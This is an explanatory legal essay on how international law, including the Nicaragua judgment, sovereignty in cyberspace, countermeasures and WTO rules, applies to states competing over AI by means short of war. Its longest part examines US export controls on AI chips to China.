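# Rules and norms for how states compete over AI short of armed conflict

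## The rules that apply between states in peacetime

Governments compete over artificial intelligence (AI) by means short of war. They withhold advanced computer chips and the minerals that chipmakers need, steal or copy each other's technology, break into foreign networks and run covert influence campaigns. Some strategists also expect them to deter one another by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. No treaty deals specifically with this competition, so general international law applies. Most of that law predates computers, and states and courts developed it with gunboats, guerrillas and trade embargoes in mind.

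The law of war applies only when hostilities between states cross the threshold of armed conflict. Below that threshold, the ordinary peacetime rules apply, and no international police force enforces them. An international court can hear a dispute between two states only if both have consented. In most disputes, then, the injured state decides for itself whether the other has broken a rule and how to respond. A binding rule therefore prohibits certain conduct and, if it is broken, allows the injured state to respond in ways that would otherwise be unlawful.

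### Treaties, custom and non-binding norms

A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that have joined it. Customary law is unwritten and binds states generally. It requires both a general practice among states and their belief that the law requires that practice (lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*). Declarations alone are not enough. The International Court of Justice (1986), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, addressed this in *Nicaragua v. United States*, a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The two parties largely agreed on what the customary rules were, but the court held that it still had to confirm those rules in state practice.

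The same rule can exist in both treaty and custom. The United States argued that the UN Charter had absorbed the customary rules on force. If the Court had agreed, the case would have ended, because the United States had accepted its jurisdiction with a reservation about disputes under multilateral treaties. The Court disagreed and decided the main claims under customary law. Because the two sources are separate, a state may sometimes suspend a treaty when the other party has broken an essential part of it, but it is still bound by a customary rule with the same content.

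A norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave. Many norms, including the UN's norms for state conduct in cyberspace, are not legally binding, but such norms can become law. In 1965 the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions do not normally bind states, condemned intervention in other states' affairs. The United States voted in favour but said on the record that it considered the text a statement of political intention, not law. In 1970 the Assembly repeated the essentials in a declaration on friendly relations between states and called them basic principles of international law. This time the United States added no such qualification, and the International Court of Justice counted that among the evidence that non-intervention had become law.

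The International Court of Justice considers that a customary rule survives breaches if states generally comply with it and treat departures as breaches. A state that breaks the rule but invokes one of the rule's own exceptions strengthens it, because the defence concedes that the rule exists. The rule weakens when a state openly claims a new right and other states come to share the claim. In its political statements, the United States gave ideological reasons for backing the Nicaraguan rebels, but its only legal argument was self-defence, so it had not claimed a new right.

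Non-binding restraint depends more directly on what the other side does. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed past attempts to limit weapons and concluded that legal status had little bearing on success. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to limit exports, has worked tolerably well, while treaties did not keep poison gas out of the First World War. Restraint held mainly because states feared retaliation in kind, and an accident could end it. Britain and Germany at first bombed only military targets in the Second World War, but in August 1940 German crews hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. Many of these cases come from wartime, when the temptation to cheat is greatest, so they may understate how much legal status matters in peacetime. Its clearest peacetime effect is on remedies,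 because a state that ignores a non-binding norm has broken no legal obligation.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Customary international law contains the same prohibition, and lawyers commonly consider it a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside by agreement.

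Only an armed attack, the gravest form of force, gives the victim a right of self-defence, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. The International Court of Justice measured an armed attack by its scale and effects. Sending an armed band across a border qualifies if the same operation by regular troops would have been more than a frontier incident. Supplying rebels with weapons is not an armed attack, though it may still be an unlawful use of force. A state can therefore suffer illegal force and have no right to respond with force, and its allies certainly have none. The United States does not accept this limit. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that self-defence is potentially available against any illegal use of force.

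Most competition over AI does not come close to violating the rule against the use of force. Refusing to sell chips is not force, though a covert operation that set a data centre on fire might be.

### Non-intervention

The next rule down forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. An act breaks this rule only if it is coercive and concerns such a matter.

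The International Court of Justice gave the choice of a political, economic, social and cultural system, and foreign policy, as examples of matters reserved to each state. It added that no general rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself. By the same reasoning, each state may decide how capable an AI system to build, or to let its companies build, unless it has made a legal commitment that limits this freedom. A political pledge is not enough. The US Congress accused Nicaragua of breaking commitments it made to the Organization of American States in 1979, including one to hold free elections, but the Court found that Nicaragua had made only a political pledge.

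Coercion is much harder to define. The Court called it the very essence of prohibited intervention, but it defined the rule only as far as the case required, and the case was mostly about armed force. Military action and support for armed subversion are the obvious forms. For other kinds of pressure, lawyers distinguish between depriving a state of free choice, which is coercion, and only making a choice less attractive, which is ordinary statecraft. They disagree about where the line falls. To prove coercion, Nicaragua had to show only that the United States meant to force a change in policies that were Nicaragua's to decide, not that it wanted to overthrow the government.

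### Sovereignty, on land and in networks

A state has sovereignty over its land, internal waters, territorial sea and airspace, and another state can violate that sovereignty without coercing anyone. The International Court of Justice found that the United States violated Nicaragua's sovereignty by flying aircraft over it without permission, some to take photographs from high altitude and one to frighten people with sonic booms. The court did not need to find that the flights involved force or coercion.

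States disagree about whether sovereignty works the same way in cyberspace. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in a May 2018 speech that Britain regards sovereignty as a fundamental principle, but one that creates no specific rule about cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. The French armed forces ministry took the opposite position in 2019, saying that a state's unauthorised penetration of French systems could itself breach sovereignty. Germany and the Netherlands also accept sovereignty as a rule, though Germany would disregard negligible effects. The African Union's 2024 common position is about as strict as the French one.

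Suppose that one state's agents enter the network of a foreign AI laboratory and quietly corrupt a training run, demanding nothing. France would consider this a breach of international law, and the victim could take countermeasures. Under the position Britain set out in 2018, the operation is unlawful only if it amounts to intervention, which requires coercion, or breaks some other rule, and it is not obvious that anyone has been coerced. The British position gives a country with strong cyber forces more freedom to act, but fewer lawful responses when it is the victim. Britain narrowed its difference with France in 2022, when the Attorney General, Suella Braverman, argued that disruptive cyber operations might count as coercive even if nobody could name a particular decision the victim had been forced to take.

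The overflight ruling supports the French side because it treats sovereignty as a rule that states can breach in itself. But it concerned airspace, where treaties had long defined what counts as entry. States routinely enter each other's computers, often to spy, and no general rule expressly forbids peacetime spying. A strict sovereignty rule for networks would make much of this illegal, which is some reason to doubt that all the governments now endorsing the rule intend to follow it.

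### Whose act is it?

A state is responsible only for its own acts, so anyone accusing a state must show that the act is attributable to it. The standard text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that codifies international law. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary international law. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

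Anything an organ of the state, such as a ministry, a spy agency or a provincial government, does in its official capacity is the state's act, even if its officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The same rule applies to a company or other body while it exercises governmental authority given to it by law. Other acts by private people and firms don't count as the state's unless they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or the state later adopts their conduct as its own. Mačák, writing about hackers outside government, reads instructions, direction and control as three independent tests.

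Control has caused the most trouble. The International Court of Justice accepted that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Nicaraguan rebels known as the contras, and had helped choose their targets. But it declined to treat the contras' killings and kidnappings as American acts, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had effective control over the particular operations in which they took place. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test of overall control, but the Court kept to its own test in a 2007 case between Bosnia and Serbia. Pfaff (2020), in *Military Ethics below the Threshold of War*, makes the good objection that the strict standard encourages governments to use proxies but discourages efforts to moderate them, because supervision could itself amount to control.

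Under the strict test, a state that sponsors an armed group can still be responsible for its own support. The United States was responsible for arming the contras, though not for what they did. Activity is also not attributable to a state merely because it takes place on its territory. The Court thought a limited traffic in arms could realistically cross Nicaragua without the government's knowledge, and hackers can likewise rent servers in a country without its government knowing. What a state must do once it knows of such activity depends on its duty of due diligence, whose scope in cyberspace is disputed.

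### Lawful replies

The mildest reply is retorsion, which is unfriendly but breaks no obligation. In its commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission (2001) gives limits on diplomatic relations, embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. A state needs no legal justification for retorsion and can use it against conduct that was itself legal. But an embargo is a breach rather than retorsion if the state imposing it has guaranteed the target free trade by treaty.

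A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as freezing another state's assets or suspending a trade agreement, and that the law excuses because the target broke the law first. The International Law Commission attaches strict conditions:

- The target must already have committed a wrongful act against the state that replies.
- That state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights without that notice.
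- The measure must be commensurate with the injury.
- It must not involve the threat or use of force, or affect fundamental human rights or the inviolability of diplomats.
- It must aim at making the wrongdoer stop and repair the damage, be reversible as far as possible, and end once the wrongdoer complies.

A countermeasure need not take the same form as the wrong it answers. If one state attacks another's networks, the victim may suspend the attacker's landing rights, although a measure closer to the original wrong is easier to defend as proportionate. The serious risk is that a state that misjudges the facts or the law becomes the wrongdoer itself, as the International Law Commission explains in its commentary. That is a problem in cyberspace, where evidence of who did what is often secret or incomplete. The duty to give notice is also poorly suited to cyberspace, and Britain denies that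 it always applies when a state responds to a covert intrusion.

It is unsettled whether allies of an injured state may also take countermeasures. The Commission called the practice embryonic and controversial and left the question open. Since 2019 Estonia has argued that states not themselves injured may take countermeasures against cyber operations to support the victim, and France has rejected the idea.

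Arguments about sabotage also raise necessity and armed reprisals. A state can plead necessity without a prior breach by the other state, but only if the unlawful act is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the state it affects. Pfaff suggests there may be room for limited armed reprisals in peacetime where other remedies fail. He concedes that lawyers generally regard them as illegal, so his argument is for changing the law.

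### Nicaragua v. United States

The Sandinista movement took power in Nicaragua in July 1979. The United States accused it of arming rebels in neighbouring El Salvador, cut off aid, and from 1981 backed the contras. Nicaragua sued in April 1984. The United States contested the Court's jurisdiction, lost, and took no part in the hearings on the merits. The judgment of June 1986 is still the fullest judicial treatment of hostile acts between states that are not openly at war. The International Court of Justice classified the main American acts like this:

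| American act | Force | Intervention | Sovereignty | 1956 friendship treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining the harbours | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Arming and training the contras | Breach | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Funding the contras | No breach | Breach | No separate finding | No separate finding |
| Reconnaissance flights | Not at issue | Not at issue | Breach | Not at issue |
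| Trade embargo | Not at issue | No breach | Not at issue | Breach |

In early 1984, people paid by a US government agency and acting on its instructions laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports. The mines damaged ships, injured people and raised insurance rates, and the United States gave shipping no official warning. The mining was simple to attribute to the United States because the minelayers had acted on its instructions, so there was no need to argue about how much control it had over them. The International Court of Justice found, by twelve votes to three, that the mining broke four rules of customary international law. It was an illegal use of force and a prohibited intervention, and it also breached Nicaragua's sovereignty and the freedom of peaceful shipping. Two of the three dissenters joined the majority in condemning the failure to warn.

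The Court found that arming and training the contras involved the threat or use of force against Nicaragua. Merely giving them money did not, but it was still intervention, because the United States meant to coerce the Nicaraguan government and the contras meant to overthrow it. Humanitarian aid could also count as intervention if it went only to the contras and their dependants rather than to everyone in need.

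The United States argued that it was acting in collective self-defence of El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and the Court held that a flow of weapons to Salvadoran rebels was not one, even if Nicaragua's government was behind it. The timing also weakened the American case. El Salvador did not publicly declare itself the victim of an armed attack until August 1984, and American support for the contras had begun months after the Salvadoran rebels' main offensive had collapsed. The Court also found that the American acts could not be justified as countermeasures. At most, the three neighbours themselves could have taken proportionate countermeasures, and a third state certainly could not use force on their behalf.

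Nicaragua's economic complaint was that the United States had ended its aid in 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent in 1983, and banned all trade in May 1985. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these steps were lawful individually, but argued that together they amounted to systematic intervention. The International Court of Justice rejected this in a single sentence, saying only that it could not regard such economic action as a breach of the customary rule of non-intervention. Its most likely reason appears later in the judgment, where it says that a state need not continue trading with another for longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. Nicaragua had no customary right to sell sugar to American buyers, so the United States was free under customary law to end that trade, and Nicaragua could still choose its own policies,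 although the embargo made them more expensive.

This gives governments that restrict exports some support, but the Court ruled only on the measures before it and did not hold that economic pressure can never coerce. Elsewhere in the judgment, it quoted a 1972 resolution in which the members of the Organization of American States reaffirmed a duty not to use economic measures to coerce one another. It never explained how that was consistent with its finding on the embargo. A country wholly dependent on a single supplier could still argue that a cut-off left it no real choice.

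The American embargo on Nicaragua was still unlawful, because it broke a 1956 treaty in which the two countries had promised each other freedom of commerce and navigation. Either could withdraw only on a year's notice, and the United States gave notice on the day it imposed the embargo. The treaty did allow measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. World trade law has a similar exception for measures a state itself "considers necessary", but the 1956 treaty lacked that wording, so the International Court of Justice concluded that judges could assess the necessity. They saw no evidence that Nicaragua had become a threat in May 1985, since its policies and American criticism of them had been much the same for four years.

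The Court ordered the United States to stop and to pay reparations. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim for compensation.

### Where AI fits badly

Courts and diplomats shaped these rules around soldiers, spies and customs officers. But private companies build most advanced AI, and their conduct counts as a state's only if one of the attribution tests applies. The same chips and models also serve both hospitals and armies; Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity. An export ban aimed at weapons therefore also affects the civilian economy, and security measures are hard to tell from commercial ones. Much of the competition is also secret. Just Security's *AI, Law of Armed Conflict, and “Liminal” Conflict* describes ambiguity and deniability as deliberate strategy among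 great powers, and an operation that no government admits to or legally defends does little to build customary law. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, Deeks (2023) doubts that states will reach global agreement on national security uses of AI without a crisis. She expects like-minded countries to follow their own values and to contest their rivals' conduct through espionage, covert action, sanctions and criminal prosecution.

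## American controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and for most of that time it has refused nearly all applications. The controls have raised disputes over whether trade treaties allow a state to withhold such goods, and whether withholding them can amount to coercion. Nobody disputes who imposed the controls, because the American government publishes its rules.

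### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, who will use it and whose technology went into it.

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, sells the H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and so scores about 15,800. The strictest controls start at 4,800. They also cover some weaker chips that have high performance for their size, because a buyer could otherwise wire many of them together.

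A seller needs a licence to ship chips above the threshold to China or to a company headquartered there, even if the company will use them in a third country. BIS announces in advance how it will treat licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses almost all of them, and under "case-by-case review" it does not commit in advance to approving or refusing.

An ordinary export ban would miss most of these chips, because factories in Taiwan make them. The foreign direct product rule therefore applies American law to a foreign-made chip if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses American tools, so a Taiwanese company selling to a Chinese one may need permission from Washington. In January 2025, BIS widened the range of destinations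 the rule covers for advanced chips (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The rule can also cover chips that Chinese companies design. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* records a warning from May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, risks violating American export controls.

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that the government considers a threat. Sellers need a licence to send them controlled goods. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. Listed firms could get round the restrictions by buying through subsidiaries, so in September 2025 BIS extended them to the firms' affiliates. It suspended that rule six weeks later as part of a truce in which, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China eased its controls on minerals.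 BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

The first controls, in October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making chips. Nvidia responded by making slower versions of its chips for the Chinese market that stayed just under the limits. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits to cover these chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that BIS also extended the equipment controls, which already applied to China and Macau, to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

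In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* described it as revising the chip controls and adding a control on the weights of certain advanced models. The rule would have sorted the world into tiers for licensing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

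That year the government also began to use chip sales as a bargaining tool. In April it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the reversal by saying that Nvidia sales had to resume to restart shipments of essential materials from China.

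The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further in January 2026, moving some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The bureau required proof that supplying China would not divert factory capacity from American customers, that the buyer had adequate security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips.

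The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left doubts about whether sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad needed a licence. Quartz (2026) described concern that firms with operations in countries like Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's most advanced chips without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) responded in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China predated the Diffusion Rule and had applied throughout.

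### The rule on remote access

A Chinese laboratory could rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap in the controls to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which held that export controls did not apply to providing computing capacity. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

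The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted remote access since 19 November 2026 by controlling the supply of chips rather than their rental. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau decides these applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

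According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, counted across all linked data centres. About 760 H100 chips reach that total, so the limit would apply to customers far smaller than a leading laboratory. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt.

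The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American parents are exempt if the seller files reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face American import restrictions or tighter chip controls. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule but, according to Morrison Foerster, keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The firm also says some of the government's statements about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements are contestable, so operators who relied on the old opinions may still have a legal argument.

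The rule had unusual political origins. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a customer suspected of passing chips to China.

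### What the controls have achieved

Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, measured by the power they draw. That is about nine times the 170 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives for the computers now running at Huawei's flagship AI data centre in Inner Mongolia. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) gives a figure of $10 billion in restricted chips, and The Information, publisher of *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, has reported more than $7 billion in sales to China that it connects with the head of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. At market prices, 1.5 gigawatts of chips would cost several times either sum, so these figures can't all describe the same trade. Huang told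 Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

Even with smuggling, China is far behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units on satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equal to 81,000 H100s (90 per cent interval 36,000 to 141,000). That was roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the world's largest. By 27 November 2026, in *Colossus 2*, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for the American site to 1.475 million H100-equivalents,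 which puts Horinger at about 5.5 per cent.

This compares two sites, not two countries, and two other Chinese data centres may slightly exceed Horinger. But production figures also suggest that China is behind. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes a much wider gap. It claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but under either, China would depend on foreign chips for several years.

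It is less certain how much of the gap is due to the controls. Cottier and Bye blame them for Huawei's lag in performance and efficiency. The controls on equipment and components may matter most, since they limit what China can make for itself. Epoch AI find that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026, and expect the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, they expect Nvidia's lead in computing per unit of memory to widen from nearly threefold to ninefold.

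Chinese companies give differing accounts of the controls' effects. Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months, but attributes it partly to a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In 2025 a Huawei executive, quoted in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the curbs. At about the same time, SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Huawei and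 Moonshot both have an interest in what they say. Huawei sells chips, and a laboratory gains from describing serious harm if it wants the rule relaxed, or from denying any harm if it wants investors.

The controls seem to delay Chinese laboratories by months but have not stopped them from building advanced models. A large approved sale of chips could undo much of the effect. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029.

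### Security or containment

The United States justifies the controls on the grounds that the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a model that designs weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that advanced models could help a rival develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. An earlier bureau rule, from 2024, adds electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and mass surveillance. China has an official policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian firms share technology with the armed forces, and an American seller cannot reliably check what happens to a chip after delivery. The controls do not look like ordinary protectionism, which keeps foreign goods out to help domestic companies, because they stop America's most valuable company from selling to eager customers.

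China says that the United States has stretched the meaning of national security to hold back a competitor. Its commerce ministry called the controls protectionism when it challenged them in December 2022. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China. Some of China's best evidence comes from American officials. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that in certain technologies the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP praised the remote-access rule for helping to protect "America's lead in the AI race". The limits also apply to Chinese hospitals and universities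 with no known military ties.

These accounts are compatible, because a lead in a general-purpose technology brings both military and commercial advantage. Sullivan presented the lead as a matter of national security. The exemption for recommender systems is some evidence that the government is trying to separate military from commercial advantage, since these systems serve advertising and online shopping, where much of the money is. The revenue-sharing deal of August 2025 is evidence against this, because a 15 per cent payment does not make a chip that is too dangerous to sell any safer. But the H20 was well below the best chips, and a government might reasonably allow sales of old models while withholding new ones. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group treats bargaining with China and strict enforcement as competing directions for American policy and expects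 something in between.

### The ban on export restrictions

The motive for the controls matters legally because the United States has promised not to restrict exports to other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which include China. Article XI:1 of the WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbids members to prohibit or restrict exports to one another, except through duties, taxes or other charges. It expressly covers restrictions that work through export licences.

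A licensing requirement is plainly a restriction if officials normally refuse the licence, and it can be one if they are slow to grant it. In 1988 a GATT panel upheld a European complaint about chips, finding that Japan had restricted exports by taking up to three months to issue licences. Case-by-case review with no deadline or promised result would probably also count as a restriction. Because Article XI exempts taxes and other charges, the United States would be safer under it taxing chip exports to China heavily than refusing them, though the US constitution forbids export taxes.

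It is less clear whether Article XI covers the foreign direct product rule. The article was plainly meant for a country that restricts exports from its own territory, and no panel has decided whether it also covers a country that restricts exports from another country's territory. Computing over the internet is a service, so a direct limit on it would fall under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. But the November 2026 rule restricts shipments of chips, which are goods, so Malaysia or Brazil could bring a complaint of its own.

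Article XI:2(a) allows temporary export limits to prevent or relieve critical shortages of essential products. The United States has not relied on it, and it would be a poor fit for controls that have lasted four years. China can also invoke Article I, which requires a member to give every other member the best treatment it gives any of them. The United States therefore needs an exception, most obviously the one for security.

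### What the security exception allows

Article XXI has three parts. Paragraph (a) lets a member keep information secret if disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and paragraph (c) covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace, such as Security Council sanctions. Neither would justify the chip controls. Paragraph (b) allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", if the action also falls under one of three headings:

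- fissionable materials, the raw materials of nuclear weapons;
- trade in arms, or in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
- action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The United States has long argued that the words "it considers" apply to the whole paragraph, so the member judges for itself and a panel can only note that it has invoked the exception. The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first WTO ruling on the clause, disagreed. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that whether an emergency exists, and whether the member acted during it, are questions of fact for a panel to decide. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing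 or surrounding a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes don't qualify unless they raise defence or public-order concerns.

The panel gave the member more discretion on the other points. A member generally decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and may not relabel a commercial interest as a security one. It must describe the interest clearly enough to show that it is genuine, and the further the situation is from armed conflict, the more detail it must give. The measure must also bear some plausible relation to that interest, but the member otherwise judges what is necessary. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was an obvious emergency and its limits on transit were a plausible response.

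The United States lost on the same clause in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged the tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2018 on security grounds, which were 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. The panels again rejected the American claim that it alone could judge whether the clause applied. They held that an emergency in international relations must be at least comparable to war in how severely it affects those relations, and that a worldwide glut of steel did not meet that standard. Later that month another panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. It accepted that the United States had serious concerns about political repression there, but found that relations had not come close to breaking down, partly because trade and cooperation continued.

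A panel would find the chip controls a closer case than the steel tariffs. Under the 2019 definition, the United States could argue that China's military build-up, the danger of war over Taiwan and repeated intrusions into American networks amount to heightened tension with a clear defence element. That argument would be harder to make under the stricter 2022 approach, because the two countries still trade goods worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year and the American government has itself approved chip sales to China. The United States would also find it harder to justify restricting chip exports to Brazil by citing an emergency with China, although it could argue that those chips might be diverted to China.

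The heading on military supplies does not require an emergency. It fits a refusal to sell to the Chinese army or to a known military supplier, and the word "indirectly" extends it to middlemen, but it fits a general ban much less well. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the remote-access rule by saying that computing power can train models "capable of supporting" military and intelligence work, but the heading covers only trade carried on for the *purpose* of supplying a military establishment. Almost any advanced product is capable of military use, so if capability were enough, the heading would allow bans on ordinary goods such as trucks.

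A 1949 precedent does support the broader reading. Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences that discriminated against it, and the United States defended them under this heading as controls on goods of military value. The GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one, with three abstentions. That was a political vote early in the Cold War, without a panel's legal reasoning. The 2019 and 2022 panels have since made the headings subject to legal review.

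The controls would easily pass the remaining tests if a panel reached them. Keeping advanced AI from a rival's armed forces is a security interest on any definition, and withholding chips is a plausible way to pursue it. Payments for licences and official talk of winning a race might lead a panel to question good faith, but they would probably not be decisive. After a full hearing, a panel would most likely find that the controls breach Article XI but that the exception excuses them for military buyers. It is unclear whether the exception would also excuse them for other buyers.

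### China's complaint and the missing appeals body

China began such a case on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. Its complaint, DS615, concerns the October 2022 controls and relies mainly on Articles I and XI. American officials replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. A WTO dispute starts with a request for consultations, and if these fail after 60 days, the complainant may ask for a panel. In 2025 the WTO still listed DS615 as in consultations, with no panel requested. The complaint predates the approvals of 2025 and 2026 and the remote-access rule, so China would probably need to widen it or start again to challenge the current controls.

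China has little reason to hurry, because the United States could keep a ruling from taking effect. A panel report becomes binding when the WTO's members adopt it, which happens almost automatically unless one side appeals. An appeal suspends adoption until the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven, has decided. That body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, when it fell below the three members it needs. The United States had blocked all new appointments, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers. A losing government can now stall a case indefinitely by appealing to a body with no members, as the United States did with the steel and Hong Kong reports in January 2023. China, the European Union and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals instead, but the United States has not.

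This also affects how China may lawfully reply. WTO members promised not to decide for themselves that another member had broken the rules, and to suspend trade concessions only with the organisation's permission, which requires an adopted report. If the respondent prevents adoption, the complainant cannot get permission. Some lawyers argue that the complainant then regains the general right to take countermeasures without permission, and since 2021 European Union law has allowed retaliation against a country that blocks a case in this way. Others answer that the promise still applies when a report is blocked. China can avoid the argument by replying in ways that break no obligation, or by invoking the security exception in Article XXI for its own restrictions, since a broad reading of that article protects both countries equally.

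### Is withholding chips coercion?

Critics also argue, without relying on trade treaties, that the controls are coercive because they leave China no free choice about how capable an AI system to build. Advanced AI requires chips that only a few companies can make, and by extending its controls to factories in Taiwan and elsewhere, the United States has closed off the alternatives as well as its own market. China and many developing countries also cite UN General Assembly resolutions against unilateral coercive measures, though these resolutions are not binding.

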